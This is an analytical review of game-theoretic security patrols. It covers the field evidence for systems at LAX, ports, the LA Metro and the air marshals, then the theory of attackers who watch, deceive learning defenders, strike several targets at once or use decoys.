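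To judge deterrence, the Coast Guard used an Adversarial Perspective Team, a group that looks at the port as terrorists would. The team considered the intentions, skills, resources and culture of people with ties to al-Qaeda, what they might attack and how far the patrols would deter them. It assessed deterrence before and after PROTECT was introduced and found that it had improved.

A group that tries to think like an attacker might notice weaknesses that the game model leaves out, such as a pier that is easy to approach at night. But the article gives no scores and doesn't say how the team reached its judgement, or whether its members knew which schedule they were assessing. The team was also involved in the change it was judging, because it had given the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol. An and colleagues credit both this guidance and PROTECT for the improvement in the patrols.

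The crews' reports have the same problem. There were no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT, and crews reported more of it afterwards. An and colleagues take this as support for the model, but crews with new instructions about what to look for might report more even on their old routes. The complete absence of earlier reports from a busy harbour also suggests that crews had not been writing up what they saw.

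Port businesses told the Coast Guard that it "seems to be everywhere, all the time". This impression is encouraging because the Coast Guard had not added boats or crews. Extra resources, which make the LAX figures hard to interpret, therefore cannot explain it. The impression could have come from less predictable schedules, more active crews or both, and a watching attacker might share it.

An and colleagues report that building the model forced the Coast Guard to re-examine its assumptions about patrols and led it to write new tactics and procedures. This benefit didn't depend on the schedules, and it may have been one of the most useful effects of the project. But the new tactics and procedures were another change that happened alongside PROTECT, so the before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from PROTECT's.

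### Fare inspections in Los Angeles

The USC group could study many more offenders on the Los Angeles Metro than at airports or harbours. Hundreds of thousands of people ride the trains every day and some don't pay, so a two-hour patrol finds enough cases to count. Kraus, a co-author of the main trial, wrote in 2016 that TRUSTS, which was used on the Metro, was the only one of these systems "truly evaluated in the field".

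Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues ran the trial on 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day, the sheriff's department picked two officers at random to check tickets for up to two hours on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations. The officers followed schedules from the game model on 11 days and schedules that chose each move with equal odds on the other 10. The two kinds of schedule ran at the same times of day and mostly alternated, and the officers were not told which kind they had.

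The researchers expected officers to become frustrated if a schedule sent them to empty platforms, so they let officers move to a more promising place and request a new schedule from there through the phone app. Officers did this on eight of the ten days with random schedules and never with the game-theoretic ones. The researchers therefore compared the model with random schedules that officers had corrected from experience, which is a harder test than random schedules alone. The pattern of requests also suggests that officers could tell the two kinds of schedule apart, even if nobody had told them about the difference.

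The results below are averages per 30 minutes of patrol. A capture is a warning, a citation or an arrest. The last row is calculated from the other figures.

| | Game-theoretic schedule | Random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Violations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

Officers on the game-theoretic schedules captured 63 percent more fare evaders. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues found statistically significant differences in passengers checked, captures, warnings and violations, all at the 5 percent level.

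The test may overstate how certain the results are. It treats each half hour of patrol as an independent observation, which gives nearly 60. The researchers' justification is that officers check different riders in different places every half hour. But half hours from the same patrol share the same two officers, the same weather and the same events on the line. A more cautious analysis would treat each day as one observation, which leaves 21. The difference between the schedules is large enough that it might well still be statistically significant, but the article doesn't report such a test.

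About 16 percent of checks led to a capture under either schedule, as the last row of the table shows. Officers on the game-theoretic schedules caught more people because they were sent to places with more riders and so checked more tickets. The share of riders dodging the fare was no higher in those places.

The model used daily ridership figures, while crowds affected the random schedules only when an officer decided to move. A third schedule, drawn at random but weighted by the number of riders, might have done as well as the game-theoretic one. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues raise a similar question about posting officers at the busiest stations. They had no time to test this but argue that riders would eventually learn where the officers were. They are probably right, but a weighted random schedule would not have this weakness.

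The researchers acknowledge that riders could not have worked out the patrol probabilities of any schedule from less than two hours of checks a day on 21 days. The results therefore don't test the central idea of a Stackelberg game, that the other side watches and adapts. The schedules were still reasonable to use because the fare game is zero-sum, so the best plan against riders who watch is also safe against riders who don't.

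In simulations of another Metro line, riders who knew the patrol probabilities dodged the fare whenever the expected fine was less than the $1.50 ticket. With random patrols, about 80 percent of them did so. In the field, where riders had not had time to learn the probabilities, only about 16 percent of the passengers checked were caught without a valid ticket or for some other offence. The two situations differ too much to compare directly, but the gap suggests that most people buy a ticket out of habit, honesty or fear of embarrassment, not because they have calculated the chance of a fine.

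A longer trial could show whether riders respond to the patrols. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues propose one lasting about a year, though they say security agencies usually avoid long experiments because they interfere with daily work. If better schedules persuaded more people to pay, officers would catch fewer evaders per check. That measure favoured the model over 21 days, but over a year it could make successful schedules look worse.

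The trial shows that officers can follow computed schedules in a busy, unpredictable setting, and that optimized patrols can produce more of the results they are designed for. It provides much less evidence about whether such patrols deter terrorists. The Metro model could use counts of actual riders, whereas experts have to guess how much a terrorist would value a terminal or a pier. Fare evaders also risk only a fine and have usually not studied the patrols, while a terrorist group may study them for months and needs to find only one gap.

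### The counter-terrorism exercise

The USC group also tested its schedules against those of human planners in an exercise reported in *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014). Eighty security officers from several agencies formed 23 teams and protected ten Metro stations for a day. The exercise had two rounds, each with three hours of patrolling and an hour of discussion. The teams followed the human planners' schedules in the first round and the game model's in the second. Officers had to spend a total of 450 minutes at the stations.

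Every half hour, observers at each station filled in a questionnaire, rating their agreement with 12 statements about security there on a scale from 0 to 5. The game-theoretic schedules scored better on 11 of the 12. The exception was the statement about whether the schedule had kept officers from taking or completing an action, which observers could hardly judge without seeing the schedule.

The twelve statements were not independent. The same observers answered all of them about the same few hours, and anyone who felt that a station was well guarded would probably have agreed with most of them. Eleven out of twelve is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for independent statements, where it would be very unlikely to happen by chance. In effect, the exercise made a single comparison between one morning's work and the next round. The report gives no significance test.

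The order of the rounds is a bigger problem, because by the second round the officers had already spent three hours in the stations and an hour discussing what had gone well or badly. They might have looked more alert and better organized with any schedule. Running the human schedules first on one day and second on another would have dealt with this, but bringing 80 officers together from several agencies is expensive, and there was only one day.

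The published account describes no test in which someone played the attacker. The observers recorded how secure a station seemed, which matters if terrorists form their impressions in the same way. A red team could have tried to work out when each station was unguarded, or to carry a dummy bag onto a platform, to test whether the schedules left gaps that an attacker could exploit.

A third Metro test concerned ordinary crime. Two teams of two officers patrolled 14 stations for two hours on each of two days, using schedules based on crime statistics. They wrote five citations and made two arrests. Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues conclude that the results validate their model of opportunistic criminals, but the test didn't compare these schedules with any others, so it shows only that officers could carry out the patrols.

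Kraus wrote in her 2016 review that the Metro experiments showed the benefit of modelling adversaries as imperfectly rational. But none of the three tests described in 2014 compared different models of the adversary. The evidence for this benefit comes mainly from laboratory experiments.

### What the auditors found

The evaluations of ARMOR, PROTECT and TRUSTS all involved the people who built or used them. Federal auditors have independently examined the air marshals, asking the more basic question of whether putting armed officers on planes deters anyone.

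GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reviewed six measures that protect air passengers. The TSA had data on how well four of them worked, including baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs. It had none for the air marshals, which cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015, even though officials said deterring attacks was one of the marshals' main contributions. The TSA had no data on whether its other measures deterred attacks either.

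The difference is partly that an agency can test a dog by hiding explosives in a suitcase, while a marshal on a flight without a hijacker has nothing to detect. The agency also can't tell whether a hijacker stayed away because of the marshal. Truthout's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures* quotes GAO's summary of the officials' explanation, that deterrence is "difficult to model, measure, and quantify".

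GAO still recommended that the TSA pursue ways to measure deterrence, starting with the air marshals, and pointed out that both GAO and the White House budget office had suggested some. The Department of Homeland Security agreed. According to the passage Truthout quotes, better information might also show the point at which additional marshals bring diminishing returns. This would also have helped the makers of IRIS, whose model takes the number of marshals as given.

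A month later, the department's own inspector general reached a similarly critical conclusion. The public summary by DHS OIG (2017) reports "limitations with FAMS contributions to aviation security" and says that the office made five recommendations, but it omits the details because they are classified or sensitive. In a follow-up, DHS OIG (2018) calculated that in fiscal year 2016 the service had spent about $222 million, more than a quarter of its budget of just over $805 million, on ground-based activities, which better flight scheduling could not improve.

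These findings are about the marshals, not the software that assigns them to flights. No schedule can help if marshals neither deter nor stop hijackers. Even if they do deter hijackers, the lack of data means we can't tell whether IRIS assigns them better than a human scheduler would. The missing evidence on deterrence limits what anyone can claim for IRIS, but it doesn't count against IRIS in particular.

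An earlier GAO audit, from May 2016, looked more closely at the assignments and confirmed that the service was using IRIS to randomize its coverage of international flights. This is independent evidence that the program had lasted well beyond its pilot phase. None of the audit's five recommendations concerned the randomization.

GAO criticized the stage before IRIS. Each year, the service divided its marshals between domestic and international flights based on its travel budget and the number of marshals, aiming to cover as many flights as possible. It did not consider risk when doing this, so it could have been covering many low-risk flights instead of a smaller number of high-risk ones. For domestic flights, it had chosen which regions to focus on by asking 30 TSA experts for their judgement, without a formal risk assessment. Officials hoped for a tool that scored the risk of each domestic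 flight, but they expected it to take another seven to ten years.

For international flights, officials met every quarter to decide what share of flights to cover at each destination, using intelligence reports and information about weak airport screening. They recorded their decisions but not their reasons, so an outsider could not check whether the choices followed the risk. They selected flights first and only then ran the program to make sure the coverage was not predictable.

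GAO describes a smaller role for IRIS than the research articles do. In the articles, the software uses the value of every flight to calculate how an attacker would respond, then sets the coverage for each flight. In GAO's account, officials divide the coverage among countries and airports, and the program makes the result hard to predict. The public report doesn't say how much freedom IRIS had to shift marshals between destinations. If it had little, the simulated gains from optimizing across a whole region would overstate the benefit to the service.

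GAO also found fault with how the service measured its own performance. The service's score compared flight coverage with a target in each of 11 categories and averaged the results. The service could appear to be exactly on target if it covered 130 percent of its target in one category and 70 percent in another, although in a security game the attacker would attack the category with the shortfall. In 2015 the service changed the score to track how it divided its resources among the categories, but GAO still found it hard to interpret. Neither version measured whether marshals had made an attack less likely.

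## Attackers who watch, learn and deceive

None of the field evaluations tested the patrols against an attacker who had studied them. The basic model assumes that the attacker knows how often each target has a guard but not where the guards are on a given day. Real attackers may know less or more than this. Where attacks are frequent, both sides can learn from them, which gives the attacker a reason to mislead the defender.

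### A hundred days of watching

Jain and colleagues simulated a patient attacker at LAX. In the simulation, the police put a checkpoint on one of five inbound roads each day, and the terminals have random values between 1 and 10. The attacker watches for up to 100 days, records where the checkpoint was and looks for recurring sequences. The researchers compared ARMOR's schedule with two that resembled the airport's old practice. One moved the checkpoint around the roads in a fixed cycle, and the other picked a road at random but never the same one two days running.

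Over 100 trials, ARMOR's schedule gave the defender a higher average payoff than either alternative. An attacker could exploit the other two with simple pattern recognition.

The comparison mixes two advantages of ARMOR's schedule, which is less predictable and also favours valuable targets. The four-target example separates them. If the patrol guards each target one day in four and draws the target afresh every day, the attacker expects 6.25 from target 1, however long he watches. If the patrol follows a fixed cycle, he can pick a day when it is elsewhere and gain 10. He can also gain 10 if the patrol never repeats a target two days running, by waiting until he sees it at target 1 and striking there the next day. If the day is fixed in advance, he averages 9 against the cycle and 6.5 against the no-repeat rule. The best coverage, drawn afresh each day, limits him to 2.44 whether or not he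 can choose the day.

### What watching is worth

An attacker needs a long time to estimate coverage accurately. If a target has a guard on 38 percent of days, his estimate will typically be off by about ten percentage points after 25 days of watching and about five after 100. In the zero-sum version of the example, his errors don't hurt the defender, because she loses no more than 2.44 on average whichever target he attacks. They can hurt her badly in the version where she would lose 20 at target 2. Even the plan with the wider margin doesn't protect her if he underestimates the coverage of target 2 by more than nine points, as he easily might after 25 days.

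In models of limited observation, the attacker starts with a belief about the patrols and revises it after each day of watching. Suppose he first assumes that all four targets are equally well guarded. If he never watches, he strikes target 1, so a defender who knew this would keep the patrol there permanently and catch him. But if he watches for even a week, he will notice the fixed patrol and strike target 2, where he gains 6. The equilibrium plan gives up the chance to exploit an attacker who doesn't watch, but it limits the defender's expected loss to 2.44 however long he watches.

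Watching also takes time and risks discovery. In a model that accounts for these drawbacks, the attacker keeps watching only as long as he expects another day's observations to improve his attack enough to justify the added time and risk. Against the equilibrium plan, those observations are worth almost nothing. An attacker who knows only what the targets are worth and attacks target 1 without watching first expects 2.44, and months of surveillance would not improve on that. Against a patrol that follows a cycle, watching raises his gain from 6.25 to 10, so it is worth up to 3.75 to him. Cheap cameras, or AI systems that review the footage, reduce the time and risk of watching, but they can't find a pattern in independent draws.

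A defender might also try to make the watching itself harder. An and colleagues call the design of such patrols an open research issue.

### What one patrol reveals about the others

Choosing a random schedule each day helps less against an attacker who sees part of that day's schedule. He might pass one target on his way to another, or have help from an insider. How the defender combines her patrols then affects what he learns, even if how often each target is covered stays the same.

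Suppose again that two units guard four targets with coverages of 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent. The method in the section on schedules draws from only three pairs of targets, none of which includes both 1 and 4, so an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that target 4 is unguarded.

A mix of all six possible pairs can produce the same coverages. The most random such mix guards targets 1 and 2 together 43 percent of the time, 1 and 3 for 25 percent, 1 and 4 for 12, 2 and 3 for 12, 2 and 4 for 5, and 3 and 4 for 3. "Most random" means it has the highest Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain an observer is about which schedule is in use and equals the sum of −p × log p over all schedules, where p is the probability of each. The table shows what the attacker can infer from observing target 1.

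| Target | Normal coverage | Three pairs, guard seen at 1 | Three pairs, no guard at 1 | Most random mix, guard seen at 1 | Most random mix, no guard at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 100% | 54% | 84% |
| 3 | 40% | 50% | 0% | 32% | 73% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 14% | 42% |

With the most random mix, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 can still infer that target 4 is less likely to have one, but he can no longer be certain. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* that no mix can entirely prevent such inferences when all the units are in use, because a unit at one target can't be at another.

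The methods that make large games solvable make this problem worse. Column generation saves time by using only a few schedules, which are easy to tell apart. In simulated air marshal games with 100 flights, it used an average of 53 different schedules. When Xu and colleagues drew 100,000 schedules from the most random mix, 99,997 were different.

They also simulated two patrols moving among nine positions. The attacker saw up to six positions at the start and struck at the end. Against the most random mix, he did little better than if he had seen nothing, because a patrol's starting point becomes less useful over time for predicting its location. Against schedules produced by column generation, he did better the more positions he saw. These were zero-sum games with random payoffs, in which any leak hurts the defender. In other games, letting the attacker see something sometimes helps the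 defender.

The remedy appeals to an agency because it changes only how the software combines patrols and leaves the coverages as they are. Finding the most random mix is very hard in general, but there are fast methods for a small number of patrols and for air marshals on simple round trips. At the time, a version for the air marshals was in pre-deployment testing.

A defender who knows which target the attacker can see has a better option. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, give an example with four targets and two units, in which the defender expects a payoff of 0 if nothing leaks. If the attacker can see whether target 1 is guarded, her expected payoff falls to −1.33 when she randomizes between two pairs of targets to guard, and to −0.89 when she randomizes over all six pairs. Her best plan always guards target 1, so the attacker learns nothing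 by watching it, and her expected payoff is −0.33.

However, in the 2017 simulations, a plan built around one leak beat the most random mix only when the defender knew exactly which target the attacker could see. It did worse when her information was inaccurate or when the attacker had fooled her into believing in a leak that didn't exist. An attacker could use this deception to draw guards away from the target he wants.

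### When the attacker sees everything

If the attacker can see every guard at the moment he strikes, and the attack is over in an instant, randomizing doesn't help the defender. In the four-target example, her best option is then to keep her one unit at target 1 and let him gain 6 at target 2. An and colleagues left real-time surveillance to future work, so PROTECT's published tests don't cover it.

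Most attacks take time, so a patrol may return before the attacker has finished. Researchers study this case in "patrolling games", where the main challenge, according to the 2015 leakage article, is to keep the time between visits short. Suppose a boat circles four piers that are ten minutes apart, and an attack takes half an hour. An attacker who starts as the boat leaves has 40 minutes, so he always succeeds. If the crew tosses a coin at each pier to decide which direction to go, the boat returns within 20 minutes half the time, before the attack is over. The attacker can't improve his odds by starting at another moment.

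The coin toss is worse if the attack takes 50 minutes, because the attacker finishes a quarter of the time, whereas a boat on the fixed circuit always catches him. So the crew would need to know roughly how long an attack takes before deciding how random to make the patrol.

### Learning from repeated attacks

So far the defender has had to rely on experts to estimate the attacker's payoffs. If the attacker strikes often enough, she can infer them from his choices.

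Suppose the defender knows everything in the four-target example except what target 4 is worth to the attacker, which is at most 6. Values below 2.44 don't matter, because she would leave target 4 unguarded anyway, so she searches between 2.44 and 6. She leaves target 4 open and sets the other coverages so that the most he can expect elsewhere is 4.2, about the middle of that range. If he attacks target 4, it is worth more than 4.2 to him; otherwise it is worth less. She then repeats the test at the midpoint of the remaining range. Six attacks are enough to narrow the value to within about 0.06.

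The drawback is that the defender must weaken her own defences to learn. In the first test, the attacker's expected payoff is at least 4.2, although the right coverages could have held it to 3.34 or less. Rangers might accept weaker protection for a few weeks, but an airport could not.

An attacker who makes mistakes can be easier to learn from, because he strikes every target some of the time, and how often he strikes each one shows how much he values it. *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (2019) cites a proof that three different patrol plans are enough to learn a model of such an attacker. Each plan still has to run long enough for the defender to observe many attacks.

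Researchers measure this kind of learning by regret, the total payoff the defender loses compared with using the best commitment from the start. The usual goal, as in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), is regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This can take a very long time. If regret after T rounds were 10 × √T, for example, the average loss per round would be 1 after 100 rounds and 0.1 after 10,000.

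*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) explains that learning is slow partly because the leader's payoff jumps whenever a follower switches to a different response. A patrol plan very close to the best one can therefore be much worse, as in the version of the four-target example where a small misjudgement sends the attacker to target 2. So the defender can't assume that a plan similar to one that worked before will produce a similar result.

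National parks have enough attacks to learn from. Perrault and colleagues report that rangers at Murchison Falls in Uganda remove more than 1,000 snares a year, although the park covers almost 4,000 square kilometres and at one point had only 60 rangers. The USC group's software for parks, PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), divides a park into one-kilometre squares and predicts where poachers will set snares, using factors such as animal density, slope and past patrols. Rangers can miss a snare, so a square with no recorded snares may be one they searched badly. Later versions allow for this by training separate models for different levels of patrol effort.

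In an eight-month field test, rangers went to 27 areas that PAWS had rated as either high or low threat. They found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-threat areas as in the low-threat ones. This is better evidence than anything from the airports, because the test could have proved the predictions wrong. But it shows only that the software can find where poachers are active, not whether they move once the rangers start to follow its advice. Some poachers do watch patrols before deciding where to go.

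### Attackers who pretend

Most methods for learning an attacker's payoffs assume that he always strikes the target he likes best. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that he can gain by acting as if his payoffs were different.

In one example, a single guard protects sites A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds at either site. The attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B, and nothing if the guard is there. If the defender knows these payoffs, she guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. He strikes A and expects 0.75, while she expects −0.25. But if he behaves from the start as though A were worth only 1 to him, she learns to divide the guard's time equally. He still strikes A, but now he expects 1.5 and she expects −0.5. She cannot detect the lie, because an attacker who really valued the sites equally would behave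 the same way.

The attacker does best by leading the defender to choose her maximin plan, which makes her worst possible result as good as it can be. Gan and colleagues prove that this holds in security games generally, provided that he can imitate any kind of attacker. The defender could have computed that plan without knowing anything about him, so she gains nothing from learning.

The same lie works in the version of the four-target example where the defender would lose 20 at target 2. Suppose the attacker acts as if target 2 were also worth 20 to him. The defender then has the patrol spend 62.5 percent of its time at target 2 and the rest at target 1. The attacker strikes target 1 and expects a payoff of about 4.4 instead of 2.44.

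An attacker can't fool PROTECT in this way, because its zero-sum model sets his gains equal to the Coast Guard's losses instead of learning them from his behaviour. A group planning a single attack can't use the trick either, because the defender has no earlier attacks to learn from. Poachers and smugglers have more opportunity, but they would have to make some worse choices to keep up the pretence. The model of this deception leaves out what both sides lose while the defender is learning.

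The defender can make lying unprofitable by committing in advance to a policy, a rule for how she will respond to whatever she learns. In the two-site example, her policy might be to guard B only 49 percent of the time whenever equal coverage seems best. An attacker who valued the sites equally would then strike B. A liar must also strike B to avoid giving himself away, and he expects about 0.5 there, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest.

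Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, compare a policy that discourages attackers from lying about their type with ARMOR's approach of using one plan for all types. In their example, two equally likely types of poacher choose between two areas. Where there is no patrol, one type gains 3 in the first area and 1/3 in the second, while the other gains 1 in either. A single plan for both types gives the defender 0. If poachers always behaved honestly, she could learn which type she faced and average 0.25. With the policy that discourages lying, she averages 0.2475, only 0.0025 less than if poachers were honest.

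The 2019 article on learning defenders reports simulations with 100 possible attacker types. When the types were random, the defender lost little by ignoring deception. She lost much more when the list included an attacker whose gains exactly equalled her losses, because the other types then had a reason to imitate him. The best policy recovered much of that loss, sometimes nearly all. The larger loss is the more relevant result, because a security agency would almost certainly put such an attacker on its list.

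Computing that policy requires a complete list of possible attackers, but Gan and colleagues also propose a simpler rule that doesn't. When several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, the defender randomly chooses one to make slightly more attractive, favouring those where an attack would hurt her less. An attacker who lies can no longer count on striking the target he wanted.

### Exploiting a learner

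An attacker who keeps up a false pattern of behaviour in effect becomes the leader, because he commits first and the defender's learning algorithm responds to him.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes how much a leader can gain against an opponent who uses a learning algorithm. If the algorithm's average regret vanishes, the leader can get at least his Stackelberg payoff by repeating his best commitment until the algorithm learns to respond to it. He can sometimes get more if the algorithm guarantees only that the learner does about as well as the best single action would have done. Some algorithms meet a stricter standard, called no swap regret, under which the learner could not have gained much in hindsight by replacing every use of one action with another. Against these, a leader can't keep getting more than his Stackelberg payoff in games where neither side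 has private information. This guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who imitates another type, because he relies on having private information.

The best way to exploit a learner can be hard to compute. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains that each action changes the learner's experience, which changes all its later responses. This difficulty gives the defender limited protection, since an attacker doesn't need the best scheme to gain, as in the two-site example, where he doubled his payoff with one simple lie.

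*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) assumes a limit on how far the follower can distort what the leader observes. It presents a simple learning rule whose regret grows at the slowest rate possible under that limit. It also gives an example in which the follower's manipulation helps the leader by partly correcting a bias in her estimates. These results are for games with smooth, quadratic payoffs and may not carry over to patrols, where the defender's payoff jumps when the attacker changes targets.

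A defender can also try to hide her intentions or exploit an attacker who learns. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) studies a leader who pays the follower to act as she prefers, and warns that a follower who also learns could refuse good offers to get better ones. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a leader who deceives a follower learning by trial and error. The leader exploits the extra weight that the follower's algorithm gives to options it has rarely tried. A poacher who returns to places where his snares worked, and occasionally tries new places, learns in a roughly similar way. However, the main theorem assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs and can see his past results, but rangers can't see those results.

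## Several attacks at once and several defenders

In Xu's general model, which covers all the deployed systems, the attacker picks one target. Korzhyk's doctoral thesis, *Security Games* (2013), cites the September 11, 2001 attacks and the 2008 Mumbai attacks as reasons to study an attacker who strikes several targets at once.

The simplest case has N equally valuable targets, m patrol units and k simultaneous attacks. If the defender places her units at random, each target is covered with probability m/N, and on average k(1 − m/N) attacks succeed. With 10,000 targets, 100 units and 700 attacks (too many for a terrorist group, though perhaps not for a group of AI agents), each target has a 1 percent chance of being covered. On average 693 attacks succeed and the patrols stop seven, but the chance that they stop none is only about 0.07 percent.

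If each successful attack does separate harm, as a bomb does, the defender should worry about the 693 successes, because her patrols have reduced the damage by only 1 percent. The second number matters more if one interception alerts everyone in time to stop the remaining attacks. If the attacker works through his 700 targets one after another and the first patrol to catch him ends the campaign, he succeeds about 98 times on average. If he strikes all the targets at once, the alarm comes too late to help. An attacker who has to avoid detection altogether would plan a smaller operation, since even 70 attacks have only about an even chance of meeting no patrol.

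The average number of successful attacks depends only on coverage, but the chance that the attacker meets no patrol also depends on how the defender combines her units. Suppose the targets form 100 blocks of 100, and she sends all her units to one block, chosen at random. Coverage is still 1 percent, and an attacker who strikes every target in seven blocks still succeeds 693 times on average, but he has a 93 percent chance of meeting no patrol. If she put one unit in each block instead, the same attack would always meet seven patrols.

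### When the attacker strikes every target

In the four-target example, the best plan against a single attack covers the targets with probabilities of 0.50, 0.32, 0.17 and 0. Suppose the attacker strikes all four at once. The possible damage is 10 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 22, of which this plan prevents 7.7 on average, leaving 14.3. A patrol that always stays at target 1 prevents 10 and leaves 12.

Randomizing helped in the original game because the defender could influence which single target the attacker chose. An attacker who strikes every target makes no such choice. Each hour of patrol then prevents a loss of 10, 6, 4 or 2, depending on where the defender spends it, so randomizing cannot do better than spending every hour where it prevents 10. She can publish the timetable safely, because he will attack every target regardless.

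These figures count only damage and leave out the 5 that the attacker loses whenever a patrol catches him. If he cares about that loss and can hold an attack back, he again has to choose which targets to attack. If the patrol always guards target 1, he will skip it and collect 12 from the other three. Against the old mixed strategy, all four attacks are still worth making, but they bring him only 9.33 in total. The defender can limit him to 8.33, the lowest possible total, by guarding target 1 two thirds of the time and target 2 the rest. Guarding target 1 that often is just enough to reduce his expected gain there to zero.

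The best plan therefore changes with the number of attacks he can make:

| Attacks available | Best coverage of targets 1 to 4 | Attacker's total expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.32, 0.17, 0 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.32, 0.17, 0 | 4.89 |
| 3 | 0.53, 0.36, 0.10, 0 | 7.07 |
| 4 | 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0 | 8.33 |

A second attack doubles the defender's expected loss but gives her no reason to change the patrols. With three or four attacks, the attacker would strike the less valuable targets anyway, so the defender moves coverage to the more valuable ones.

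### How several attacks change the theory

*Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) studies the general version of this problem, in which each side's payoffs from separate attacks add up. Several results for single attacks no longer hold. For example, if patrol units can guard any target, the defender's best plan against one attack always keeps the attacker's payoff as low as possible, but the best plan against several attacks may not.

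Korzhyk's thesis explains this with two targets, two attacks and one patrol unit. Both targets come under attack whatever the defender does, so she should put the unit where it helps her most. Suppose guarding the first target raises her payoff by 10 and lowers the attacker's by 3, while guarding the second raises hers by 4 and lowers his by 8. Guarding the second target would minimize the attacker's payoff, but she does better to guard the first.

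A defender whose patrols the attacker can't observe can still find a plan quickly. Korzhyk and colleagues give an algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium. It starts with no patrol units, when the attacker strikes the targets worth most to him. It then gradually adds coverage and adjusts both sides' probabilities so that neither side can gain by changing its plan. The thesis proves that this takes at most six phases per target. As with single attacks, any equilibrium strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker.

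The thesis works through a game with four targets, three patrol units and two attacks. In equilibrium, the defender always guards the second target, and the attacker always strikes it because an attack there is worth 1 to him even when the target is guarded. The other three targets are covered 81, 68 and 52 percent of the time, which makes attacking any of them worth slightly less than 1. He chooses among those three at random for his second attack.

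If the attacker does observe the patrols, finding the best plan is NP-hard, even with a single patrol unit. To prove this, Korzhyk uses patrols that can deter an attack on a target but can't stop one once it has begun. Suppose it takes 60 percent coverage to deter an attack on target A, where the defender would lose 10. Targets B and C need 50 percent each, and she would lose 7 from an attack on either. Guarding A prevents the most loss per hour of patrol, but it leaves her with 40 percent of her time, which is too little to deter an attack on B or C. Guarding B and C instead uses all her time and prevents a loss of 14. With many targets, this becomes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag.

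The computational hardness is mild, because the knapsack problem is difficult only when its numbers have many digits, and estimates of terrorists' payoffs have few. A more practical difficulty is that an attacker who watches the defender first may now call for a different plan from one who doesn't. Dog teams and harbour patrols could use the same plan in both cases when they faced a single attack, but a defender who expects several may have to judge how much the attacker has seen.

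All these results assume that the damage from separate attacks adds up. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, object that this misses dependencies between targets in complex networks, and they drop the assumption. Suppose two power lines supply a town and either is enough on its own, so there is a blackout only if both are lost. If the attacker can cut both lines, one guard who never leaves the first line prevents the blackout, even though the attacker knows where the guard is. In a model that gave each line half the value of the blackout, the guard would prevent only half the damage.

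### Alarms and decoys

An attacker with several teams can also use one of them to draw the patrol away. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (De Nittis and Gatti, 2018) studies one patrol that moves through a network of places. Every target has an alarm that never fails or goes off by mistake. Each attack takes a certain time, and the patrol stops it by arriving before it ends. The attacker can see where the patrol is. De Nittis and Gatti motivate the model with three of the Paris attacks of November 2015, which took place within about 1,150 metres of one another.

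Against a single attack, the patrol's best plan is to wait at a well-chosen spot and take the shortest path to the alarm. A second attack makes planning much harder. In one example, the patrol can get from one target to another before an attack ends, but not there and back. If both alarms ring together while the patrol is at the first target, it can deal with that attack and still reach the second target in time. The attacker does better to attack the second target, wait for the patrol to set out, and then attack the first. The patrol can then save only one target, and it would also have lost one by staying put.

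The possibility of a second attack can make the shortest path the wrong one. In another example, the patrol can reach the alarm in three moves or in four. The four-move route is still fast enough and stays close to a second target that might be attacked next. At one point on the three-move route, a new attack would guarantee the loss of one target.

If the number of attacks is fixed and small, a computer can find the best response in time polynomial in the size of the map. If the number can grow, the problem is NP-hard, even when all the attacks come at once. The defender is unlikely to know the number. De Nittis and Gatti prove that a guess that is off by one, in either direction, can leave her with an arbitrarily small fraction of what she could have saved. For example, a defender who expects too many attacks may ignore the early alarms while she waits for an alarm at her most valuable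 target that never comes.

That result is less serious than it sounds, because a ratio can be tiny even when little is at stake. Measured as a difference, the worst extra loss from misjudging the number by one is about the value of one top target, and it grows with the size of the error.

A defender who doesn't know how many attacks to expect could toss a coin at each alarm to decide whether to respond. De Nittis and Gatti compare this with fixed rules for responding, on maps chosen to be the hardest for such rules. With five attacks, the coin toss saves at least 54 percent of what a defender who knew the number would save, compared with 25 percent for the best fixed rule. The coin toss helps because the attacker can't count on a decoy to draw the patrol away. With 100 attacks, though, both figures are about 1 percent.

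### Defenders who push attacks onto each other

The models so far assume that one defender controls all the patrols. In practice, an airport, a port and a power company each protect their own property, and an attacker who finds one of them well guarded may turn to another. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) analyses what happens when each defender looks after only her own interests.

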